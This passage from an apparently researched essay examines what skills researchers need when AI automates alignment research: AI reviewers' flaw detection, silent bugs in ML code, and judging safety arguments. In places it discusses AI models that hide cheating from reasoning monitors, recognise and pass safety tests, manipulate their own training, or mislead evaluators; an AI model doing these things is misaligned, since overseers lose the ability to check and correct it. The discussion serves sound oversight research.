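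*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models with a human evaluator on published papers about microbes and cancer. The human found four errors in how the papers presented results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one of them, a miscalculated percentage, and the other models found none. But GPT-5 also found three errors that the human had missed. With so few errors, we can't rank GPT-5 against the human, though they seem to catch different ones.

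The most relevant test, *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), is about experimental design. It took 1,858 experiments from papers singled out by leading machine learning conferences and used AI to edit one flaw into a copy of each. The edit typically changed 2 percent of the text. For instance, it might give one method more tuning than another, or pair a claim with a metric that doesn't measure it. A model then saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design both times, which would happen 25 percent of the time by guessing.

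Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9 percent of the pairs. In practice, a reviewer gets one design and no sound version to compare it with. When the models scored each design separately on a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score in only 68.8 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

These figures could be too low, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, and their human validators judged only about 86 percent of the flaws to be real and important. They could also be too high, because real proposals often have several flaws that interact. The validators were checking the quality of the test and knew that one design in each pair had been altered, so we can't tell whether a researcher would do better than Opus 5.

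The models often noticed the flaw but accepted the design anyway, because the flaw was standard practice, because the proposal described it openly, or because extra detail made the design look more rigorous. In the shadow evaluation, AI reviewers similarly listed fatal flaws among minor ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) suggests that models are less likely to accept a proposal when its flaw is severe. GPT-5.4 approved 77 percent of 100 sound research proposals, but only 1 percent after the researchers planted severe flaws in them. It was too lenient towards proposals with subtler flaws that nobody had planted. This test has not yet covered missing baselines.

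### Which of the four they miss

AI auditors that read only the paper are worst at detecting selection, which is when a research system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the best. Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor given only the paper caught 32 percent of these cases and wrongly flagged 25 percent of the clean ones. Its accuracy was 53.5 percent, barely better than chance. When it also had the logs and the code, it caught 67 percent and its accuracy rose to 70 percent.

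A human expert would also struggle with the paper alone, since it omits the failed attempts. The remaining third of the cases is more informative, because the auditor had the evidence and still missed the problem. The auditor was a small, fast model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from Luo and colleagues that cover other flaws as well as selection. Overall accuracy was 53.7 percent from the paper alone and 81.5 percent with the records of the research process. Access to those records seems to matter more than anything a reviewer could do with the paper.

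There is hardly any evidence on whether models can judge noise between runs. Alharbi's models could recognise a p-value that contradicted the sentence it appeared in, but the test did not cover whether three runs were enough or whether the authors had counted the right observations. None of the eight categories of flaw in *Tampered ML* is named for noise between runs or for picking the best of many attempts.

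AI reviewers do somewhat better with baselines and definitions of success, judging by *Tampered ML*, which includes unfair comparisons and mismatched metrics. But the edited design describes the unequal tuning or the wrong metric, so those flaws are visible in the text. A missing strong baseline is harder to notice, and the tests described here don't measure how often AI reviewers notice one.

How well an AI does these checks also depends on what it is asked to look for. Alharbi's models caught 22.2 percent of the errors, up from 12.1 percent, when prompted to compare the paper's claims with its tables and figures. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went from 29 to 61 percent on the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a review with detailed instructions. On the harder pairs in *Tampered ML*, models improved when they were told that one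 design had a flaw, and improved further when they were told the type of flaw. Some of this knowledge can go into a shared prompt, but the person who writes it has to know to ask about selection, noise, weak baselines and convenient definitions, and the person who reads the answer has to decide whether a reported flaw is serious enough to reject the result.

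## What must a researcher be able to debug without AI?

A new run or a better baseline helps only if the code computes what the researcher thinks it does. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something goes wrong, but machine learning code can fail silently, running to the end and printing a plausible score despite a bug.

### Why machine learning code fails silently

Andrej Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives several examples of bugs that produce no error message, because every operation is legal. A programmer who mirrors training images may forget to swap the labels "left" and "right". The network can still score well, because it can learn to detect mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. Another programmer means to limit the gradients (the numbers that determine how training changes each weight) but limits the loss instead, so training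 ignores the most unusual examples. In a third case, an index is off by one, and a model that should predict the next word receives that word as part of its input. The first two bugs make the score a little worse than it should be, and the third makes it far too good.

The fault may also be in code the researcher didn't write. For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a library for building neural networks, and found 77 silent bugs that others had reproduced. In one report, a toy model scored 100 percent after training, but only 50 percent on the same data after the user saved and reloaded it.

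Tambon and colleagues attribute this to changed weights, but the printed loss was still exactly zero. For this kind of loss, zero means the model assigns all its probability to the right answer on every example, so accuracy should have been 100 percent. Someone who knew this would suspect the accuracy calculation before the model.

### The parts of debugging

Debugging intuition includes predicting a result, noticing when the actual result differs, proposing causes, and choosing a test that distinguishes them. In the deception project from the first section, a researcher expects the dummy program that always replies "Done" to score 100, but it scores 86. Either some answers are missing or the grader misreads some of them, and counting the stored answers will show which.

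Research on programmers has focused more on how they find the cause of an error than on how they notice one. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in Debugging Computer Programs*, asked 16 professional programmers to find one error in a sales-report program while thinking aloud. They received the correct output along with the wrong one, so they didn't have to work out what the program should have produced. An alignment researcher rarely has the correct output, because finding it is the purpose of the experiment.

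Vessey classed half of the programmers as experts based on how smoothly they worked, including how rarely they jumped around in the program. Experts took about 15 minutes on average on an easier version of the error and 17 on a harder one, while novices took 20 and 36. Some of this gap comes from the classification itself, since people who keep going back tend to take longer. But managers' ratings predicted speed less well, and the fastest programmer had two weeks of professional experience and was rated a "novice" by the managers.

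The experts responded to what they saw in the program and its output, while the novices held on to early ideas about the bug's cause. In a 1985 journal article on the same experiment, Vessey adds that experts surveyed the problem broadly and thought about how the whole system worked. Some novices also looked broadly but had trouble seeing how the parts fitted together.

Across all sessions in Alaboudi and LaToza's (2020) *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, developers who had found the right cause of a bug before they could edit the code had about five times the odds of fixing it. Twenty developers received three small web programs, each with one bug, and were asked to write down possible causes. Among developers without extra help, 3 of 27 proposed causes were correct when the developers had seen only the program's behaviour, 9 of 35 after they had read the code, and 15 of 38 after they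 could run and edit it.

Suggesting two possible causes, one of them correct, helped developers debug, but pointing them to suspicious lines didn't significantly help. Alaboudi and LaToza write that the suggestions made success six times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio adjusted for task and experience. The unadjusted success rates were 16 of 20 with suggested causes, 13 of 20 with suspicious lines and 11 of 20 with neither. An AI could suggest causes, but it might not always include the right one, and somebody has to notice the problem before asking.

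Professionals don't always debug as methodically as this experiment required. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) observed 12 developers on 17 tasks in their own projects. They often worked from vague speculation and learned just enough about the code to fix the bug. This is efficient when a fix is easy to check, such as when a web page that wouldn't load now does. In research, the only symptom may be an odd number, and a change can make the number look normal without removing the cause. For example, a researcher who gets 86 from the dummy program could divide by the 86 answers received instead of the 100 tasks. The score would become 100 percent, but 14 answers would still be missing.

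### What the standard controls catch

One of the quickest checks is to train a model on a handful of examples and see whether it can memorise them. Karpathy uses as few as two and expects the loss to reach its minimum, usually zero. Sophos (2020), a security company, suggests about 100, and says a model can fail because the code accidentally skips a layer or contains a step that gradients can't pass through. A model that passes can learn something, but not necessarily the right thing. It can also memorise wrong labels, and it will pass even more easily if the answer has leaked into the input.

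Shuffling the labels at random removes any real connection between them and the data, so the model should do no better than guessing. A higher score can reveal that test items have leaked into the training data. But a model that can't learn because of a bug will also score at the level of guessing, so it will pass this check.

Feeding the model a constant input, such as all zeros, shows how well it can do without the data. If it scores no better on the real inputs, it isn't using them. The test also shows when a high score comes from unbalanced labels. If 90 percent of the transcripts are honest, for example, a model that always answers "honest" is right 90 percent of the time. The test can't detect clues in the inputs that give away the label, because replacing the inputs removes those clues.

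A researcher can check the code's arithmetic against a case worked out by hand. An untrained classifier that gives ten labels equal probability should have a loss of −log(1/10), or about 2.30, so a different value before training means something is wrong. To check a grader, the researcher can label 20 answers by hand and compare those labels with the grader's. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) mentions a similar check for wrong gradients, comparing the gradient with a numerical estimate. If the loss is *w*² and *w* is 3, the gradient should be 6, and moving *w* slightly in both directions confirms it: (3.01² − 2.99²)/0.02 = 6. A correct gradient of the wrong loss will pass this check, and the hand-labelled answers don't test the grader on kinds of answer they leave out.

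Karpathy also uses gradients to find which inputs an output depends on. If the prediction of the tenth word depends on the tenth word itself, the code has the off-by-one bug. A researcher can run this check without knowing what the right prediction would be.

The slowest check is to read the raw data. Karpathy reports spending hours on this and finding duplicates and corrupted labels. He recommends looking at the data immediately before they enter the model, because preprocessing may have changed them. In the deception project, this means reading the exact text that the model receives and returns. A reader can then see that an answer breaks off halfway, or that the grader has labelled a refusal as a false claim. But reading a sample can easily miss rare faults. If 1 percent of transcripts have a fault, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of them (0.99⁵⁰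 ≈ 0.605). And if the script has loaded the old model, every transcript may look reasonable.

### A shuffled-label run that scores 68 percent

In a hypothetical example, a team trains a classifier to tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones. Half the transcripts are labeled deceptive and half honest, and the classifier scores 84 percent on 500 test transcripts. As a control, the team shuffles the labels, has the script split the transcripts into training and test data, and retrains the classifier. It should score about 50 percent, but it scores 68. The standard error for guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 18-point gap.

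One possible cause is that the script has put some transcripts into both sets. Each of these has the same shuffled label in both, so a model that memorises the training data will get it right. On the other test transcripts the model can only guess. If *f* is the share of test transcripts that are also in the training data, then

*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.5 = 0.68

and *f* is 0.36, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. This would mean that 180 of the 500 test transcripts overlap. If the model memorised only 80 percent of the overlapping transcripts and guessed on the rest, the overlap would have to be 45 percent, so 36 percent is the minimum if overlap is the only cause.

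The script may also have read some of the labels from an old, unshuffled file. Or the labels may be less balanced than the team believes, since a model that always gives the same answer would score 68 percent if 68 percent of the test labels matched it. To separate these causes, the team can remove every test transcript that is also in the training data and repeat the shuffled run. If overlap was the only cause, the score will fall to about 50 percent. If the score stays well above that, the team can next do a run with constant input. That run will score about 68 percent if the labels are unbalanced and about 50 percent if the script read the old file.

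If the cause was overlap, the original 84 percent was also too high. If the model had memorised the same 36 percent of transcripts in that run, its accuracy *a* on the others satisfies 0.36 + 0.64*a* = 0.84, so *a* is 75 percent.

The same control would miss a different leak. Suppose the script that collected the deceptive transcripts added the line "session closed" to the end of each, and the script that collected the honest ones didn't. The classifier could score nearly 100 percent by checking for that line. Shuffling the labels removes the link between the line and the label, so the control scores 50 percent and the experiment appears to have no leak. The control would also miss identical transcripts saved as separate entries, because each copy gets its own shuffled label and memorising one doesn't help with the other. A person who read the transcripts side by side could notice both problems.

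### What to know and what to look up

A researcher doesn't need to remember much syntax to debug. Suppose the grader in the deception project contains this line:

`rate = sum(a == "Done" for a in answers if a) / len(answers)`

It counts the answers that say "Done", skips the empty ones and divides by the total number of answers. A researcher who has forgotten that `sum` counts each true statement as 1 can look it up in seconds. But they have to notice on their own that empty answers are left out of the numerator and still counted in the denominator, because otherwise they have no reason to look anything up. They can then predict that the dummy program will score 86 percent if 14 answers are empty.

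Some silent bugs come from library calls. Karpathy describes people confusing two commands that rearrange a table of numbers. If a table has the rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, turning its rows into columns gives the rows 1, 4 and 2, 5 and 3, 6. Refilling the numbers in order into three rows gives 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6. Both results have three rows and two columns, so no error appears. But if each original row was one training example, the second command can mix examples together. The researcher can look up which command does which, but must already know that a table can have the right shape and the wrong contents.

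It has become harder to tell from someone's code whether they have this understanding. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects. When code compiles and passes its tests, mentors can no longer infer that the person who submitted it could have written it or can explain it. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated reply. A better test for a researcher might be to predict the output of a short script before running it, without AI.

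### How well people understand AI-written code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared how well 35 students, academics and professional developers found bugs in code they had written themselves, code they had written with an AI chatbot, and code they had never seen. Participants first wrote two short programs, one with AI and one without, unaware that they would later have to search them for bugs. The experimenters then planted small errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, which participants had to find by reading the code without running it.

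| Code | Average time to write | Planted bugs found | Average time searching | Share of marked spots that were not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

With AI, participants spent about ten minutes less writing code and half a minute more searching it for bugs, but they missed 20 percent of the bugs, compared with 11.5 percent in code they wrote alone. They missed a third of the bugs in code they had not seen before, even though the programs were short and they knew there were bugs to find. Such code is closest to what a researcher faces when an agent has written a script alone.

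Part of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the bugs in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code. Remembering the original only helps when somebody changes a correct line afterwards, because when an AI writes the line wrong in the first place, there is no correct version to remember. The experiment may therefore make people look better at catching an AI's own mistakes than they are.

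All the participants' programs had passed the experimenters' tests before the bug search began, so the tests did not show who understood their code. It was not clear that participants checked AI-assisted code more than their own, and ten admitted that they had looked at the AI-assisted code only superficially. One summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Participants who relied more on generated code took longer to find bugs, though the reliance may not have been the cause.

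Other experiments have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 participants that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI, and another with 15 in which an AI assistant improved performance but not understanding of the code. In a third, 54 students built websites, and those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, the gap between people with and without AI was largest in debugging. Most of these studies are small, and several relied on students, but the lower scores of those who used an agent are worrying for research, where agents now write much of the code.

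*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave students deliberately faulty AI code. About 64 percent of them agreed that they understand their own code better than an AI's, and about 52 percent said the bugs were easy to find and fix. These are opinions, and a student who missed a bug could well think the exercise was easy.

### How well AI debugs research code alone

AI agents are good at fixing code that crashes. In the shadow evaluation, they did all the engineering. An error message gives an agent something to work on, and the agent can tell it has succeeded when the message disappears. A silent bug produces no message, so the agent has nothing to start from and no such way to tell whether its fix worked.

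There is much less evidence on silent bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that some problems specific to a field or dependent on the code's meaning were hard to fix automatically and still needed a person. Kong and colleagues report that AI does far worse at writing research code than on benchmarks that mainly reward pattern matching. Both papers review earlier work, so current models may do considerably better. In Lim and colleagues' study, an agent found the setting that had cut off its model's answers, but only after the setting had distorted earlier scores. These findings don't show how often an agent catches a silent bug when nobody has said that anything is wrong.

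### Can tests replace close reading?

In February 2025, Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming in which the developer accepts all the AI's changes without reading them and pastes any error messages back to the AI. Feng and Liu point out that he meant it for throwaway prototypes. They think research can't adopt the habit, because a false claim can mislead a whole field, which is worse than losing an afternoon to a buggy prototype.

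But running tests will often be better than reading the code when someone can state the correct output in advance, as with 20 hand-labelled answers. What a program does is what matters, and a test measures this directly. A computer can also repeat a thousand tests after every change, whereas people are unreliable readers. Oertel and colleagues' participants missed a third of the bugs in unfamiliar code. Most of the controls above work without anyone reading the script.

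Testing works less well for the main result of an experiment, because nobody knows in advance what it should be. No test can confirm that a model makes 24 false claims if the experiment exists to find that number. Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of. When an AI writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose an agent assumes that an empty answer is an honest one. It writes a grader on that assumption, then a test to check that the grader labels an empty answer "honest". The test passes. Having the agent write more tests may not help, but a person who reads the test can see the mistake.

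A researcher could test all the code but closely read only the lines that determine the score, which load the model, divide the data, choose which text the model learns from and grade the answers. In a project of 2,000 lines, that might be 100. Most mistakes in the rest, such as a badly labelled plot, are easy to see or don't affect the result. The researcher still has to trace the score back far enough to find all the lines that affect it. The text "session closed", for instance, came from a script that collected transcripts before anyone had written the classifier.

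## What skill does it take to judge an alignment argument?

Suppose the team in the deception project has fixed every bug, and further runs confirm that its training lowers the number of false claims. The developer now wants to know whether the model is safe to release. A low count supports the conclusion that it is safe only if dishonesty about impossible tasks goes along with dishonesty elsewhere, the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and it has no other way of doing serious harm. Rerunning the same test doesn't support any of these premises, however well the code works.

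### Why nobody can just try it

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a petri dish harms nobody, but the cells may react differently from a person.

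Developers who want an AI to make money can test it first on simulated trades, then on trades with real money, and then on raising a company's value. The possible losses grow with each step, but a company can survive many of them and learn from each. Even vague work, such as a document about company culture, eventually has some effect on profit. In alignment, the equivalent last step would be to release a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, and see whether it causes a catastrophe, after which there might be no second attempt.

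The note's author thinks automated alignment research can keep up only if people find tasks with feedback that is fairly safe and fairly direct. One reader replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between releases. If that continues, each model is a reasonable stand-in for the next. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan that relies on this, in which people and AI agents assess whether the next generation of agents is safe, and those agents then help to assess the generation after. But the chance of having made a mistake grows with each assessment. If each of ten assessments independently has a 2 percent chance of approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. A dangerous agent approved by mistake would then help to assess its successors.

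### How much a proxy shows

Bowkis and colleagues mainly argue that research like this could produce a confident but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI sabotages it. They think the assessment depends heavily on two judgements: how much we can learn about a property from a proxy for it, and how to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. They expect people to make systematic mistakes in both, and they expect AI agents that learn from people to make the same mistakes.

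We can express the first judgement in numbers. In an invented example, safe models always pass a test and unsafe models pass it 20 percent of the time, so a safe model is five times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the odds were even beforehand, a pass lowers the risk that the model is unsafe from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

But someone has to find out how often unsafe models pass, and nobody has a collection of advanced unsafe models to test. Researchers can train weaker models to misbehave and count how many the test catches. If it catches 80 of 100, the 20 percent pass rate looks well supported, but it applies to the new model only if that model would misbehave in a similar way. If an unsafe version of the new model would recognise the test and pass 80 percent of the time, a pass favours "safe" by only 1.25 to 1 and the risk is still 44 percent. The test would catch 80 of the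 100 weaker models in either case, so the researcher has to use other knowledge to decide between the 20 percent and 80 percent estimates.

A proxy can also stop working once someone trains on it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues on models that cheat at tasks and reveal their intention to cheat in their written reasoning. Training against those stated intentions hid the cheating without removing it, so anyone who used the written reasoning as a proxy would have seen an improvement.

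So far, people have invented most of the measures that agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own measures at some point. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later project that uses it, yet a reviewer who checked those projects one at a time could find each one sound.

### Three tests with one flaw

Suppose the new model passes three tests, each of which favours "safe" by 5 to 1. If the tests are independent, the researcher can multiply 5 × 5 × 5 to get odds of 125 to 1, a risk of about 0.8 percent. But if all three share one flaw, so that an unsafe model that passes one will pass them all, the second and third passes add nothing. The odds are still 5 to 1 and the risk is about 17 percent, more than 20 times as high as with independent tests.

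Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 10 percent of unsafe models can recognise and pass every test of this type. Each of the other 90 percent has an independent 1 in 9 chance of passing each test. Each test by itself still lets through 20 percent of unsafe models (0.10 + 0.90/9). The table shows the risk that remains after a model passes every test.

| Tests passed | Independent | Some unsafe models recognise every test | All tests share one flaw |
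|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% | 17% |

In the middle column, more tests of the same type cannot bring the risk below about 9 percent. A fourth test that those models can't recognise, and that also favours "safe" by 5 to 1, would lower the risk from 9.2 to about 2 percent. A researcher who sees the shared flaw would therefore ask for one different test instead of seven more of the same type.

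Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how a language model's character works. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten can fail at once, even though each paper may be correct given its assumptions. Pieces of evidence can also share a source of error because the agents that produced them have the same weights or training data, or because the reviewers have the same biases.

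Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others don't show up even when someone compares every pair of results. Suppose an unsafe model always passes either all three tests or exactly one, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. It passes each test half the time, and any two results are independent of each other. But it passes all three a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth you would get by multiplying the three pass rates. If safe models always pass, and the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the chance that it is unsafe after three passes is 20 percent, instead of the 11 percent you would get by treating all three results as independent.

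The links can also change when a new model arrives. Many papers might leave out the possibility that a model manipulates its own training to protect its goals, because no current model can do so. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next model could, these papers would all fail together.

Relying on a few key papers simplifies the problem, but it requires trusting whoever picked them, which may be an AI agent. Safety engineers can also use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which. Software can calculate the overall risk from the diagram, but the calculation leaves out any dependence that nobody has drawn.

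### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a score improved. This covers much research on making AI more capable and some alignment research, such as lowering the rate at which a model cheats. In ordinary empirical science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or which explanation fits the results. In conceptual research, people have to make up their minds before anyone can run a decisive experiment or check a proof, so they can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

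He is more hopeful about scores and experiments because people have a good record of checking them. New data often settle disagreements among biologists and physicists, and mathematicians are fairly good at telling whether a proof is right. Alignment researchers can also inspect and alter the inside of a model more freely than neuroscientists can a brain, and they can run experiments at computer speed. Companies want to automate biology and other sciences, so they have a financial reason to get better at checking this kind of work.

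Disagreements in conceptual research last much longer, so Carlsmith trusts human evaluation less there. He places several kinds of alignment work in this category, including descriptions of how a future system might cause harm, attempts to define agency, and overall strategies. He classifies research by how people can check it, regardless of how much insight it took to produce. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Some alignment ideas have moved from pure argument to experiment as models became capable enough to test them on.

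Even with the work sorted this way, argument matters in more than one group of projects. Carlsmith grants that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because it has to fit many kinds of evidence together. Single experiments can depend on an argument too. Suppose two tests of the same model find false claims in 5 and 30 percent of answers, and both figures stay the same when the team repeats the tests. Repeating them doesn't explain the gap. Someone has to suspect that the tests measure different things, perhaps because only one counts "mostly done" as a false claim, and the team can then check that idea in minutes.

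### Would success with experiments help with arguments?

Carlsmith argues that if AI could do empirical alignment research as well as top human experts, researchers could use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether those people do better after listening to two AIs debate. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to arrive at them. They could also ask an AI whose training data ends at a certain date to predict events that have happened since.

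These experiments could rule out bad methods. If a debate between AIs doesn't help people find a planted error, there is little reason to rely on it for a real one. Showing that a method is good enough is much harder, because people can only plant errors they know how to make. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in conceptual fields, where there are fewer known answers, but says that analytic philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a forceful objection, even when they disagree about the big questions. He also doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them.

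Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem with training an AI on something people can check and hoping the skill carries over. Researchers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI may have learned only to predict the results of bad tests. To find out, someone would have to judge its new designs, which is what people found difficult in the first place.

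A little evidence suggests that general ability carries over to judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects 951 critiques of arguments about topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. AI models rated the critiques, and each model's error measured how often it put two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater had scored far apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5. In general, the models that do better at other tasks also did better here.

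But letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with and without such reasoning. The version with reasoning scored higher in six pairs, lower in three and the same in one. No difference was larger than 0.015, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.02. They suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. They didn't test that explanation, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

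### What a judge of arguments has to do

One skill is stating what would refute a claim. In the deception project, the team could decide in advance that its method has failed if the model doesn't make fewer false claims on a new set of tasks. Otherwise, the team could interpret a decrease as honesty and an increase as greater confidence, and no result would refute the claim that the method works.

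Another skill is finding the premise that an argument needs but doesn't state, or that it hides in an innocent-looking sentence. One of the arguments that Cooper and colleagues use tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One plausible but mistaken critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who rejects all morality could accept it. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because calling all her beliefs true includes calling her moral beliefs true. The three human raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. Both critiques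 lead to the same verdict on the argument, so a judge who looks only at the verdict can't distinguish them.

Alignment arguments can hide a premise. The argument "The model passed our honesty test, and the test is valid, so the model is honest" depends mostly on the claim that the test is valid, even though that claim looks like a technical detail added to a measurement.

A judge can also test an argument by building a counterexample, a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. A model that reports failure after every task is a counterexample to the claim that a model is honest if it makes few false reports. It shows a gap in the reasoning even if no such model exists yet. A team can often train one and see whether the test catches it.

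Tracing shared assumptions means listing what has to be true for each piece of evidence to count, then looking for items that appear more than once. Suppose the team has three tests. The first counts false claims, the second asks the model about its own earlier actions, and the third looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The third can share an assumption with the first even though it doesn't rely on what the model says. If the team trained it to recognise deception using transcripts labelled by the first test's grader, a mistake in that grader affects both tests. To notice this, a researcher has to know where the labels came from, which a summary of the three results could easily leave out.

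### Can people measure or learn the skill?

The ratings by Cooper and colleagues come close to measuring how well someone judges arguments. They reason that it is easier to agree on whether an objection is good than on who is right. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good hardly matters if someone defending the view is discussing only finite cases. Raters therefore give each critique an overall score, along with separate scores for how central its target is, how much damage it does, whether its claims are correct and how clear it is. This takes about 5 to 15 minutes for a short argument and critique.

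The raters sometimes disagree about a critique's strength even when their overall scores are close. Four of them scored a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Some of the difference came from how they divided credit between strength and centrality, since the rater who gave the highest strength score also gave one of the lowest centrality scores. Cooper and colleagues advise multiplying strength by centrality instead of using either score alone.

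The dataset has limits as a test for researchers. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the next most active rater rated 211, so a high score mostly means agreeing with one person. A judge could also score well without assessing the argument, because critiques by AI tend to be weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell.

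To test the skill of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI agents predict sets of related events. People could take the same test. For example, they could be told that each of three flights from one airport is late 10 percent of the time, then asked how often all three are late on the same day. Someone who multiplies and answers 0.1 percent has overlooked that bad weather can delay all three, and checking the airport's records would reveal the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also propose hiding errors in a collection of papers and having a second team look for them with AI help. Comparing the team's results with and without that help could show how much its own skill contributes.

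Researchers could also use material like this for practice. They could rate fifty critiques without AI, compare their ratings with an expert's and read the reasons for the largest differences. Cooper and colleagues tested AI models rather than people, so their results don't show whether such practice would help. The short course for medical reviewers barely helped them, which is discouraging, but it was probably much too short to teach judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect that choosing and training judges carefully would improve human judgement, but probably not enough.

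### When skilled people make the same mistake

Even a researcher who is excellent at all of this may share a blind spot with everyone else in the field, as skilled physicists did when they believed in the aether. If each of five reviewers independently misses a flaw half the time, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time (1 in 32). If they miss it for the same reason, all five will miss it half the time, and their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems. An AI trained for human approval may also learn to make the errors that reviewers miss, so keeping researchers able to judge arguments unassisted may not be enough.

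Carlsmith replies that the first goal is only for AI to do research as well as the best human experts. Anyone who thinks people could solve alignment without AI must already believe that people can recognise a solution. But he sees a weakness in this reply, because people evaluating a colleague's work usually know that the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an AI. He compares it to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't invent one so consistent, and who would have much less reason to believe the same alibi from a superintelligence.

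He therefore wants researchers to study the AI as well as its work. They could train it on physics problems they can check, test whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to decide how far to trust it on problems they can't. This works only if the AI isn't deliberately misleading them. The researchers would still face a difficult judgement about whether reliability in physics is a good proxy for reliability in alignment.

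Another reply is that nobody needs to judge the whole argument. A reader of the note on unsafe feedback imagined a famous mathematician approving the maths while engineers approve the design, but wouldn't trust the world's safety to it. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing an argument helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Some parts will still be hard to judge, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. The parts can also share assumptions, so reviewers may judge each part correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion about the whole.

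*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields, though it may be harder to verify. Engineers, for instance, can approve a nuclear reactor without causing a meltdown because they have tested the materials and understand reactors well enough to predict how one will behave in conditions they have never tried. Alignment researchers don't yet understand AI behaviour that well, and until they do, a safety case will depend more on their judgement.

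Flawed human judgement can still be useful if its flaws differ from the AI's. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 percent of the bad arguments that an AI agent writes. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut this to 4 percent if the two made independent mistakes, but adding a copy of the first would leave it at 20 percent. Adding a person with the same miss rate who works out the objections alone would probably bring it somewhere in between. Reading the AI's review first makes the person's mistakes less independent, because it may influence where they look and which objections they take seriously.

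## Which of these skills fade when AI does the work?

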